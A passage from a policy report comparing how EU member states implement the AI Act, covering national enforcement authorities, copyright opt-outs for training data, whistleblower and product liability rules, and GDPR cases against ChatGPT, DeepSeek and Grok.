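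The bill's clause on unlawful uses of AI, which Burelli had dismissed as probably superfluous, became the basis for the heaviest addition in the Italian package.

### Other national laws and bills

Elsewhere, national legislation mostly sets up the system for enforcing the Act. DLA Piper compared seven countries in late 2025 and added notes on several others. Germany's draft made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, the main market surveillance authority and left financial AI to the financial supervisor. The drafters deliberately passed over the federal data-protection commissioner. The Federal Network Agency opened a help desk for companies before it had any legal power under the Act.

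Spain set up a dedicated agency, AESIA, under a 2023 decree, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Spain's bill follows the Act's rules on prohibitions, transparency and high-risk systems. Poland's draft also proposed a new body, a Commission for the Development and Safety of AI, but made the digital minister the notifying authority. Ireland designated 15 existing authorities, from finance to health, and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. The Spanish, Polish and Irish bills were still pending in June 2026, according to Cullen International. Denmark passed its law, which focuses on oversight and enforcement, in May 2025.

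| Provision | Kind | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Irish and Polish bills and Danish law: authorities and their powers | Implementation | The state |
| Italy: ACN and AgID as authorities | Implementation | The state |
| National scales of fines, below the Act's ceilings | Permitted option | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
| Italy: telling workers about AI | Permitted option | Employers |
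| Italy: reuse of patient data | Permitted option under the GDPR | Researchers |
| Italy: parental consent under 14 | Option for data, add-on for access | Companies that offer AI to the public |
| Italy: limits on professionals, doctors and judges | Add-on | Deployers |
| Italy: preference for domestic data centres | Add-on | Public buyers |
| Italy: deepfake offence | Add-on, in general criminal law | Anyone who spreads the content |
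| Italy: offence of missing safety measures | Add-on | Makers, sellers and professional users of AI systems |

Some of these national additions are legally more secure than others. The deepfake offence is probably compatible with the AI Act, which regulates how companies mark artificial content but lets member states punish people who use it to harm others. The limits on professionals are easier to challenge because they restrict the use of AI systems that the Act leaves unrestricted.

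*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. More than half of them apply the Act. Thibault Schrepel, a scholar of competition law and technology, similarly concludes that enforcement is now a greater challenge to the single market than national rules are.

The count supports that conclusion's claim about rules, with some reservations. It gives a short act that names a regulator the same weight as an act that creates new crimes. "More than half" also means that a sizeable minority of the laws may do something other than apply the Act. The claim about enforcement is closer to a forecast, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet and national authorities have had little chance to disagree over them. The forecast is still sensible, because differences between the authorities are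 already visible.

### Why the same text can produce different results

The AI Act lets each state decide what sort of body enforces it. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) sorts the choices by whether a state concentrates supervision or spreads it out, whether it uses an existing body or a new one, and whether that body covers one sector or all of them. Cyprus, for example, planned to make its communications commissioner the notifying authority, the main market surveillance authority and the contact point. The same office would both designate the certifiers and deal with unsafe products they had let through, whereas Italy gives those jobs to separate bodies.

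*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Two-thirds of the countries spread enforcement over several sectoral authorities, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. The distinction is not always clear. Cabas Arráiz counts Germany as centralised, although its draft law left whole sectors to other supervisors. In April 2026, Cullen International (2026) found that nine states had given enforcement powers to telecoms regulators.

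The kind of authority that enforces the Act matters because no authority can investigate everything. Suppose a recruitment tool tends to reject older applicants and also has a flaw that lets outsiders read applicants' CVs. A cybersecurity agency such as Italy's ACN is well placed to find the flaw but might never test for age bias. A data-protection authority would probably first check whether the firm was allowed to process the CVs. A telecoms regulator may wait for complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them. One country could therefore order the firm to fix the security flaw while another orders it to fix the age bias, even though their authorities enforce the same articles.

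This is an inference from what such bodies usually do. Parisini and Dervishaj relied mainly on formal documents written before the authorities had begun work, and had no operational evidence. Article 70 also narrows the gap by requiring every authority to have staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Parisini and Dervishaj point out that authorities may struggle to hire such people, since private employers often pay more.

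Independence may matter as much as expertise. Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to act independently and impartially. Italy's ACN and AgID are government agencies whose directors sit on a coordinating committee in the prime minister's office. That does not prove interference, but a data-protection authority with guaranteed independence from ministers would find it easier to investigate a system the government had bought.

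Member states also write their own penalty rules, within the caps set by Article 99. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, with the higher figure applying to large companies. States decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital that neglects human oversight might pay a large fine in one country and nothing in another. They can also have courts impose the fines, as Denmark does for data-protection fines. A regulator that must persuade a court will probably bring fewer cases and prepare them more carefully.

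National authorities also differ in their attitudes to punishment. According to DLA Piper, the French ministry department in charge of AI strategy preferred educating companies to punishing them, while Spain's data-protection authority had said publicly that it would penalise AI systems that misuse personal data. If the Italian offences apply as drafted, a provider could face a criminal investigation in Italy for a dangerous mistake that would lead to advice in France.

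### What reaches the developer of a frontier model

None of the national provisions in the table specifically regulates frontier models. The closest is Article 3 of the Italian law, which explicitly covers general-purpose models. It requires developers to train them through processes whose accuracy, safety and transparency are guaranteed and supervised, and it calls for security controls throughout a model's life. On their own, these provisions would create a national safety duty for frontier developers, but Article 3(5) rules out any obligation beyond the AI Act, so they are statements of principle.

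The draft decree on powers also covers providers of general-purpose models, because it takes its list of covered companies from the AI Act. But it leaves the AI Office's powers intact, so ACN gains no power over the models themselves.

National law can still affect a frontier developer in its other roles. A developer that offers its own chatbot in Italy faces the parental consent rule, though it could argue that Article 3(5) confines the rule to data protection. The AI Office's exclusive competence over that chatbot under the AI Act would not stop an Italian court from applying Italian criminal law. A developer that only supplies the model inside someone else's hiring tool may also risk prosecution if courts treat it as part of the value chain of a high-risk system. This is the most plausible way for a national addition to the Act to affect the model itself, since a developer worried about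 prosecution might change the model for everyone. Article 26 also makes it an offence to extract text or data in breach of copyright law, which matters to developers because they need a great deal of text to train their models.

Public buyers can also influence developers, though less forcefully. Italian procurement platforms may favour models with high standards of security and transparent training methods, but developers can ignore that preference if they accept losing some sales.

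Italy's other additions apply to deployers and ordinary users. Doctors must make the decision themselves, accountants must tell clients about their use of AI, and judges may not delegate rulings to it. The additions also cover people who spread deepfakes. These rules can change how people in Italy use a frontier model, but they don't give any Italian authority a say in how its developer builds or tests it.

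## Copyright, whistleblower and liability rules that each country writes into its own law

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but it relies partly on directives that each state must write into its own law. One directive defines the copyright opt-outs that a developer has to respect, another protects employees who report breaches of the Act, and a third determines who is liable when a defective AI product injures someone. National courts settle most disputes about these rules. The developer of a model that only the Commission supervises can therefore still face different copyright, employment and liability rules from one country to the next.

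### Which copyright opt-outs count

Developers train models largely on text and images copied from the web. Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, the EU's 2019 copyright directive, allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rights holders can opt out by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. The AI Office enforces this duty, but the directive and the national law that transposes it determine whether a particular opt-out is valid.

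The directive mentions machine-readable means only as an example of how to opt out. Germany's copyright act requires them for works online, while the Dutch act keeps the directive's "such as". Despite this looser wording, an Amsterdam court took a strict view in 2024, in a case Dutch news publishers had brought against a media-monitoring service that copied their articles. The publishers had used robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers should leave alone, to block several named AI crawlers but not the defendant's, and the court found no valid opt-out against the defendant.

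In Hamburg, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, for downloading a picture from the website of a photo agency whose terms of use prohibited automated downloading. The photographer lost in 2024 because the court accepted that LAION was doing scientific research, which has its own copyright exception that rightsholders cannot opt out of. The court also suggested that a ban in ordinary language could count as machine-readable if technology existed to detect it. The appeal court rejected this view in December 2025. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, it held that machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, not just detect it, and that the photographer had not shown this was possible in 2021.

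Two months earlier, a Danish court had been more generous to website owners. A housing website had posted a ban on data mining on an ordinary web page linked from its footer, and another company scraped the site anyway. The court held that the notice was an appropriate opt-out even though the site had not put it in robots.txt, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026). The case did not involve AI training, but the court applied the same article of the directive.

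A developer whose crawler obeys only robots.txt could therefore infringe copyright in Denmark by copying a page that it might lawfully copy in Germany. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* argues that the Amsterdam judgment treats an opt-out as an instruction to machines, while the first Hamburg judgment treats it as a declaration to people, and that the two readings cannot coexist for long. The conflict may shrink without any change in the law, because the Hamburg appeal court was judging the technology of 2021 and language models can now read terms of use quite well.

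Developers can avoid the problem by respecting every opt-out that any national court might accept, but they lose some training data. They can also copy the material outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so a Danish publisher may have no Danish claim over copying in California. The AI Act's drafters anticipated this, and under recital 106 the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the developer trained the model. That lets the AI Office act against the developer, but it doesn't give the publisher a claim for damages.

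In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which technical opt-out methods signatories of the Code of Practice should recognise. A common list would help developers write their policies, but it would not bind a national court that read the directive differently.

### *Like Company v Google* at the EU court

The Court of Justice can settle the directive's meaning for every member state, and *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) is its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over its chatbot, Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publisher's main example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise the article, Gemini added the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. The Budapest court referred four questions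 to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the Court on the case, recommended that it decline to answer the training questions, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company was also relying on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications, and training is not an online use.

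Szpunar answered the questions anyway, in case the Court chose to address them. In his view, training involves copying, but the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits it. Developers may not, he says, take works from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and would accept a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This position is close to the first Hamburg judgment, but it is also compatible with the appeal court's result, since crawlers in 2021 could interpret much less. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that some of these views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

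The opinion does not bind the judges, who are deliberating and have not set a date for judgment. If they follow Szpunar's advice, they will rule on chatbot answers and leave the disagreement over opt-outs unresolved. The LAION case could then matter more to developers. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Germany's top civil court was about to refer that case to the Court of Justice.

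### Whether a model contains copies

Even if a developer copied its training material lawfully, the finished model may be able to reproduce parts of it. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT produced the lyrics of German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, reports that the court accepted that the mining exception can cover assembling training data, but held that a model able to reproduce lyrics word for word may itself be a copy of them. OpenAI has said it will appeal.

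The post criticises the court for treating statistical relationships as if they were stored copies. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* similarly argues that the legally sensitive act is producing the output, whatever happened during training. The Munich court's view is still defensible. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Simple prompts were enough to get the lyrics out of ChatGPT, so the Munich case might well meet that test. By contrast, England's High Court, which is no longer bound by EU law, held in the same month that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Getty Images has permission to appeal.

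The disagreement determines what a court can order. If only the output infringes, the developer can comply by filtering out song lyrics. But if the model itself is a copy, filtering its output does not end the infringement, and a rights holder could ask a German court to stop the developer from distributing the model in Germany while it stayed lawful elsewhere. Such an order would be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights, because they cannot recall what people have already downloaded. Retraining without the lyrics would fix the problem, but it would change the model for users in every country.

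Copyright is therefore one area where a single national court could directly affect a frontier model. A ruling would affect training data, licence fees and availability, but would have very little influence on whether anyone tests the model for dangerous abilities.

### Protection for employees who report breaches

If a developer hides a bad test result, the AI Office may never learn of it unless someone inside the company reports it. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection has applied since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has its own reporting channel.

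The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and job applicants, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. They can report to their employer or go straight to an authority. The employer may not retaliate, and if it dismisses someone after a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive generally protects people who go to the press only if earlier reports brought no adequate action, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

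Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the directive, and most missed the deadline. Germany's law took effect in July 2023 and Poland's in September 2024. The Court of Justice fined Poland €7 million in April 2024, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. On 6 March 2025 it fined five more states:

| Member state | Lump sum | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €34 million | None |
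| Czech Republic | €2.3 million | None |
| Hungary | €1.75 million | None |
| Estonia | €500,000 | €1,500 until it complied |
| Luxembourg | €375,000 | None |

Germany's fine is by far the largest, partly because the Court considers the size of a state's economy. The money goes to the EU budget, so it did not help employees who lacked protection in the meantime. If a German AI company dismissed an engineer in 2022 for reporting a breach of EU law, the engineer could not invoke the untransposed directive against the company and had to rely on whatever protection German employment law already offered.

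The whistleblower directive sets minimum standards that states can exceed, and for an AI developer's employees the biggest difference between states is what they may report. The directive covers breaches of listed areas of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act adds breaches of that Act. But an employee might be worried about something that breaches neither, such as a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, since the Act mostly does not apply to unreleased models. Irish law also protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it breaks no specific rule. This matters because several American developers have their European headquarters in Dublin. In a country that stayed close to the directive's minimum, the same employee might have no protection.

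Penalties and compensation for retaliation also differ by country. In Ireland, an employer that penalises a whistleblower commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and compensation for unfair dismissal can reach five years' pay. Italy's anti-corruption authority can fine those responsible for retaliation between €10,000 and €50,000. German law compensates whistleblowers for financial losses, but lawmakers dropped a proposed right to compensation for distress in the final negotiations. The directive also lets each state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. This could determine whether a researcher in a small safety team reports a problem, because only three or four people might have seen the result in question.

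Differences between national whistleblower laws have a limited effect on frontier models because most of the people who build the models work outside the EU. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but will find it very hard to use Irish or German employment law to challenge a dismissal in California. These laws are more useful to the smaller number of staff in Europe, and to employees of companies that build products on the models.

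### Liability when a product causes harm

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims under the new directive because it covers software, including AI, and lets people seek compensation for more kinds of damage, such as psychological harm.

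Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, a frontier developer can be liable for its own product, and for a model built into another company's product if a defect in the model made that product defective. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool would have to rely on another law. It applies to products released after 8 December 2026. However, a substantial modification or update after that date can bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers update their models often, so older models may not stay outside the directive for long.

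The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) requires maximum harmonisation, except where it provides otherwise, so that manufacturers face the same liability and consumers get the same protection throughout the single market. The Court of Justice had already ruled in 2002 that the 1985 directive did not let states go further, when it found against France for making suppliers liable on the same terms as producers. Jones Day nevertheless describes the 1985 directive as minimum harmonisation and the new one as a departure from it. National rules that go further on product liability have therefore long been legally risky.

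The main exception concerns the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The defence suits frontier developers, since users and researchers regularly find model behaviour that nobody predicted. But the relevant time includes the period when the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and can update it would therefore struggle to rely on what experts knew when it released the model two years earlier.

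Article 18 lets states depart from this defence. They can keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, and introduce new ones for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. They must notify the Commission, whose opinion on a new measure is not binding. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether. Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

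Suppose a household robot runs on a frontier model, and an unusual combination of ordinary instructions makes it spill boiling water on its owner. If no expert could have discovered the flaw, the developer might owe compensation to an owner in Finland but not to one in Germany. The law of the country where the injured person lives usually applies, provided the manufacturer sold the product there, so the developer cannot avoid Finnish law by setting up in Germany.

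Article 18 may also be the clearest lawful way for a state to adopt a rule aimed specifically at advanced AI. A parliament that could not require a licence for frontier models might still be able to remove the defence for products that contain them. This would give developers a financial reason to look harder for hidden defects, although it would not let the state inspect models.

Other differences are less clearly lawful. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. This will matter especially for AI, because an injured person can hardly explain what went wrong inside a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording that could make the presumption easier to obtain, although the directive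 does not expressly let states change the threshold. Denmark plans to keep a rule that requires distributors to prove they did not make a defective product dangerous. The Danish government argues that the directive does not cover this rule because it concerns a separate kind of liability.

National procedure also affects what evidence companies must disclose in court. The directive lets judges order companies to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form. Some states are writing new rules for this, while others rely partly or wholly on existing procedure. Where judges use this power readily, a lawsuit could force a developer to disclose internal test records that a national market surveillance authority could obtain only through the Commission.

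National law still largely governs claims based on fault. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A person who cannot use the product liability rules, perhaps because the loss was purely financial, must rely on ordinary national law, and the burden of proof and available compensation vary by country.

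Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive when Reed Smith counted, with less than four months to go before the deadline. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along, and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person will have to argue under the old law, where it was never entirely clear that software counted as a product. National courts must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot contradict the wording of the national law.

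### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty binds governments, which must carry it out through national law or practice. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private firms, which include frontier developers in most of their business, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose.

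Three parties or signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* have chosen different ways to address private firms, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will apply the convention's obligations to them through the AI Act, so its ratification adds little for developers that already comply with the Act. Norway will also apply the obligations to private firms, but its declaration names no particular law. Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures but has not specified any.

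By October 2026 the Council of Europe's AI treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least three members and one other signatory must still ratify. If the United States ratified, it could choose "other appropriate measures" for the companies that build most frontier models and argue that its existing laws were enough.

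## National data-protection authorities and the same AI model

National authorities enforce the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. They were investigating ChatGPT in 2023, three years before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. GDPR enforcement is therefore the best evidence of what happens when many authorities apply the same law to the same AI developers. The comparison is limited because these authorities examine how a company uses personal data, not whether its model could help with a cyberattack.

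### How one authority comes to lead

Each authority has jurisdiction in its own territory. When a company processes personal data across borders, the GDPR's one-stop-shop system puts one authority in the lead. This is the authority in the country of the company's main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can put those decisions into effect, that office is the main establishment instead. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for all four.

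The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including those in countries where the processing substantially affects residents. They have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority accepts the objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit. The Board has one month, or two in complex cases, to settle the dispute by a two-thirds majority, after which a simple majority is enough. The lead authority must then follow the Board's decision in its own final decision.

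This procedure can make a lenient lead authority stricter. After several authorities objected to an Irish draft decision on WhatsApp's privacy notices, the Board required a much higher fine, and Ireland fined the company €225 million in August 2021, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. But other authorities can object only once there is a draft. Until then, an authority unhappy with a slow lead authority can handle purely local cases or take urgent measures lasting at most three months.

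Under the GDPR, a company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can investigate and fine it. Appointing a legal representative in the EU doesn't change this. The GDPR also applies in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so such a company could face proceedings in 30 countries over one chatbot.

### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, subject to conditions. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and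 GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. Only Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), announced on 20 December, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little, and had failed to check users' ages or report the March 2023 breach to the authority.

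By then OpenAI had an establishment in Dublin. It had formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its sanctions proceedings. The Garante sent Ireland the parts of the case it considered ongoing and kept the breaches it considered finished.

On 18 March 2026 a Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision because the Garante was no longer competent. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the Board, under which a pending case moves to a newly established lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. It rejected the distinction between finished and continuing breaches because, to apply it, a court would have to examine the merits of a case to decide which authority could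 bring it. Other authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

*Establish, Then Escape*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that the ruling may put the launch period beyond any authority's reach. An authority takes the lead because a company has an establishment on its territory, and OpenAI had no such establishment when the breaches took place. The commentary goes too far in saying that Ireland had no connection to the conduct. People in Ireland could also use ChatGPT, and the Irish authority could have acted for them as the Garante did for Italians. It is less clear that the Irish authority can now punish OpenAI for what it did to people in Italy. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations.

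Under the Rome ruling, a developer can take a case away from an authority by having an establishment recognised elsewhere before the final decision. OpenAI formed its Irish company six days before the Italian ban, and the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, so the ruling does not establish that the move was regulatory arbitrage.

### DeepSeek and Grok

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no recognised office in the EU, as was the case for OpenAI at the start. In January 2025 the Garante barred DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, according to *Establish, Then Escape*. Under the Rome court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened a recognised office in one member state, authorities in the others would lose all their unfinished cases.

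The ban applies to DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so an Italian company can still run one on its own servers without sending data to China. That is sensible for data protection, but such a ban would do little about a model that was dangerous in itself.

A lead authority can act for the whole EU at once, as Ireland's did with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, and in August 2024 the Irish authority urgently applied to Ireland's High Court to stop it from training Grok on the public posts of EU users. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports a second intervention in November 2026, in which the Irish authority asked X to suspend training models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot,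 had gathered about other people. X did so.

An AI agent with access to someone's email can also read messages from people who never agreed to its use. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages and have now committed not to. Its talks with the companies took weeks, whereas the Garante took 19 months to go from its ban to its fine. But the Commission does not name the companies, and a private commitment gives other developers less guidance than a reasoned decision would.

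A data-protection authority that is not the lead authority can still act against the people who use a model. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2026) formally warned users of Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that generating and sharing content about people without their consent can seriously breach data-protection law. The Italian authority can enforce that law against a user in Milan without going through the Irish authority.

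### Does a model contain personal data?

Authorities also disagreed about whether large language models store personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that they do not. Training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numerical relationships, which in Hamburg's view no longer refer to identifiable people. On that reading, merely keeping a model on a server would fall outside the GDPR. People could still demand correction or deletion of what a chatbot wrote about them, but not of anything in the model itself. Unlawful training would also not make later use of the model unlawful.

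Two months later the Irish authority asked the Board for an opinion, noting that the national authorities had "no harmonised position". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, concludes that Hamburg's view does not hold for every model. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and researchers have extracted such data from some models. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training material or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot be anonymous.

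The Board's position is stronger because it depends on what information people can get out of a model rather than how the model encodes it. The Munich court took a similar approach to song lyrics in the copyright case against OpenAI. Hamburg's conclusion can still be right for a particular model. If a developer shows that its model is anonymous, the Board agrees that unlawful training should not affect the model's later use.

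The opinion leaves that assessment to the competent authorities, case by case. According to DLA Piper (2026), the French authority requires anyone who trains a model on personal data to analyse the risk of re-identification, whatever the result. Authorities can also differ over the legal basis for training. PPC Land reports that an analysis of 19 sets of guidelines and regulatory actions found deep disagreement despite an apparent consensus.

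The one-stop-shop only partly prevents conflicting answers, because it assigns an authority to each company rather than to each model. Suppose a hospital in Hamburg and an insurer in Paris each run the same downloaded model on their own servers. The Irish authority may lead supervision of the developer, but the Hamburg authority supervises the hospital and the French authority the insurer. If the model contains personal data, each authority should consider whether the organisation it supervises properly checked that the developer had trained the model lawfully. One authority might accept a short review of the developer's documents, while the other expects technical tests.

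### Slow cases and early results

The most often quoted figures on GDPR enforcement are hard to interpret. PPC Land cites EDPB data showing that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In 2025 Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. Ireland's authority imposed about €531 million in fines that year, nearly half the EEA total, and almost all of that came from one decision against TikTok. These totals partly reflect where large companies have their headquarters, and many complaints don't deserve a fine. The campaign group noyb says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies, but billions of euros in fines are still under appeal.

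Individual cases are better evidence of delay. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority for refusing to investigate a complaint about Meta's handling of sensitive data. The complaint dated from the day the GDPR took effect, nearly seven years earlier. Authorities in at least five countries investigated ChatGPT after its launch, and a court overturned the only final decision that resulted.

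National courts also make enforcement uneven, because each authority has to defend its decisions before its own country's judges. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. It largely upheld the findings against the company but ruled that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

Much of what the authorities achieved came outside final decisions. Italy's ban lasted less than two weeks and led to changes in a product used worldwide. In June 2024, after pressure from the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause plans to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts from the EU. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on what the models could produce. The Cross-Border Data Forum article argues that companies would not have made such changes voluntarily. This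 can't be proven, but the timing of OpenAI's changes supports it. People in other countries also benefited without their own authorities having to act.

Because no lead authority oversaw OpenAI in 2023, one national regulator could act within ten days of the breach, but OpenAI could also face a separate investigation in every country where people used ChatGPT. A single European supervisor might have obtained the same changes for everyone, or it might have spent months consulting first.

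### New deadlines for cross-border cases

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to speed up cross-border enforcement of the GDPR. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). Authorities have so far handled shared cases under their own national procedures. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, differences between these procedures have made the one-stop-shop less effective.

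The new rules set the same conditions for admitting a complaint in every country. Complainants and companies under investigation will have the right to be heard and to see provisional findings. Investigations must finish within 15 months, or 12 months in simple cases, and complex cases can be extended by up to 12 months, according to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*. The European Parliament's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025) records the Swedish Parliament's objection that the law intruded on matters the EU should leave to its members.

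The deadlines should help most where a lead authority has left a complaint untouched for years, because the other authorities will get a draft to object to much sooner. They will help less where an authority lacks enough staff. Even 15 months is slow for frontier AI, and a complex case could take 27 months before any objections reach the Board or any appeal reaches a court.

### Did this record lead to central supervision of AI models?

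The AI Act gives the Commission the role that the GDPR divides among national authorities, and commentators often connect the two. Tech Policy Press uses the GDPR's one-stop-shop as an example when it discusses whether EU bodies or member states should enforce digital law, and Christoph's case for central fining also draws on the GDPR. These arguments support the design but don't show why lawmakers chose it. Experience with the GDPR could have influenced them, since they negotiated the chapter on general-purpose models in 2023, when complaints about slow GDPR enforcement were already familiar and Italy had just banned ChatGPT. The Italian fine and its annulment came too late to influence them.

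The GDPR still applies to the personal data in a model's training material, alongside central supervision under the AI Act. If a developer moved its European headquarters from Dublin to Paris, the Commission would still supervise its models under the AI Act, but the developer's lead data-protection authority would change from the Irish to the French one. On the Rome court's reasoning, any unfinished Irish case would also move to the French authority.

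## Stricter national rules in finance, the environment and product safety

The EU has argued about national additions to EU rules for more than twenty years, mostly those on tax forms, insurance, landfill and toys. Businesses still want fewer of them, and BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' lobby, asks for "stronger monitoring and discipline in Member States". Few people have tried to measure the burden these additions cause, and their results support a weaker complaint than the one businesses usually make.

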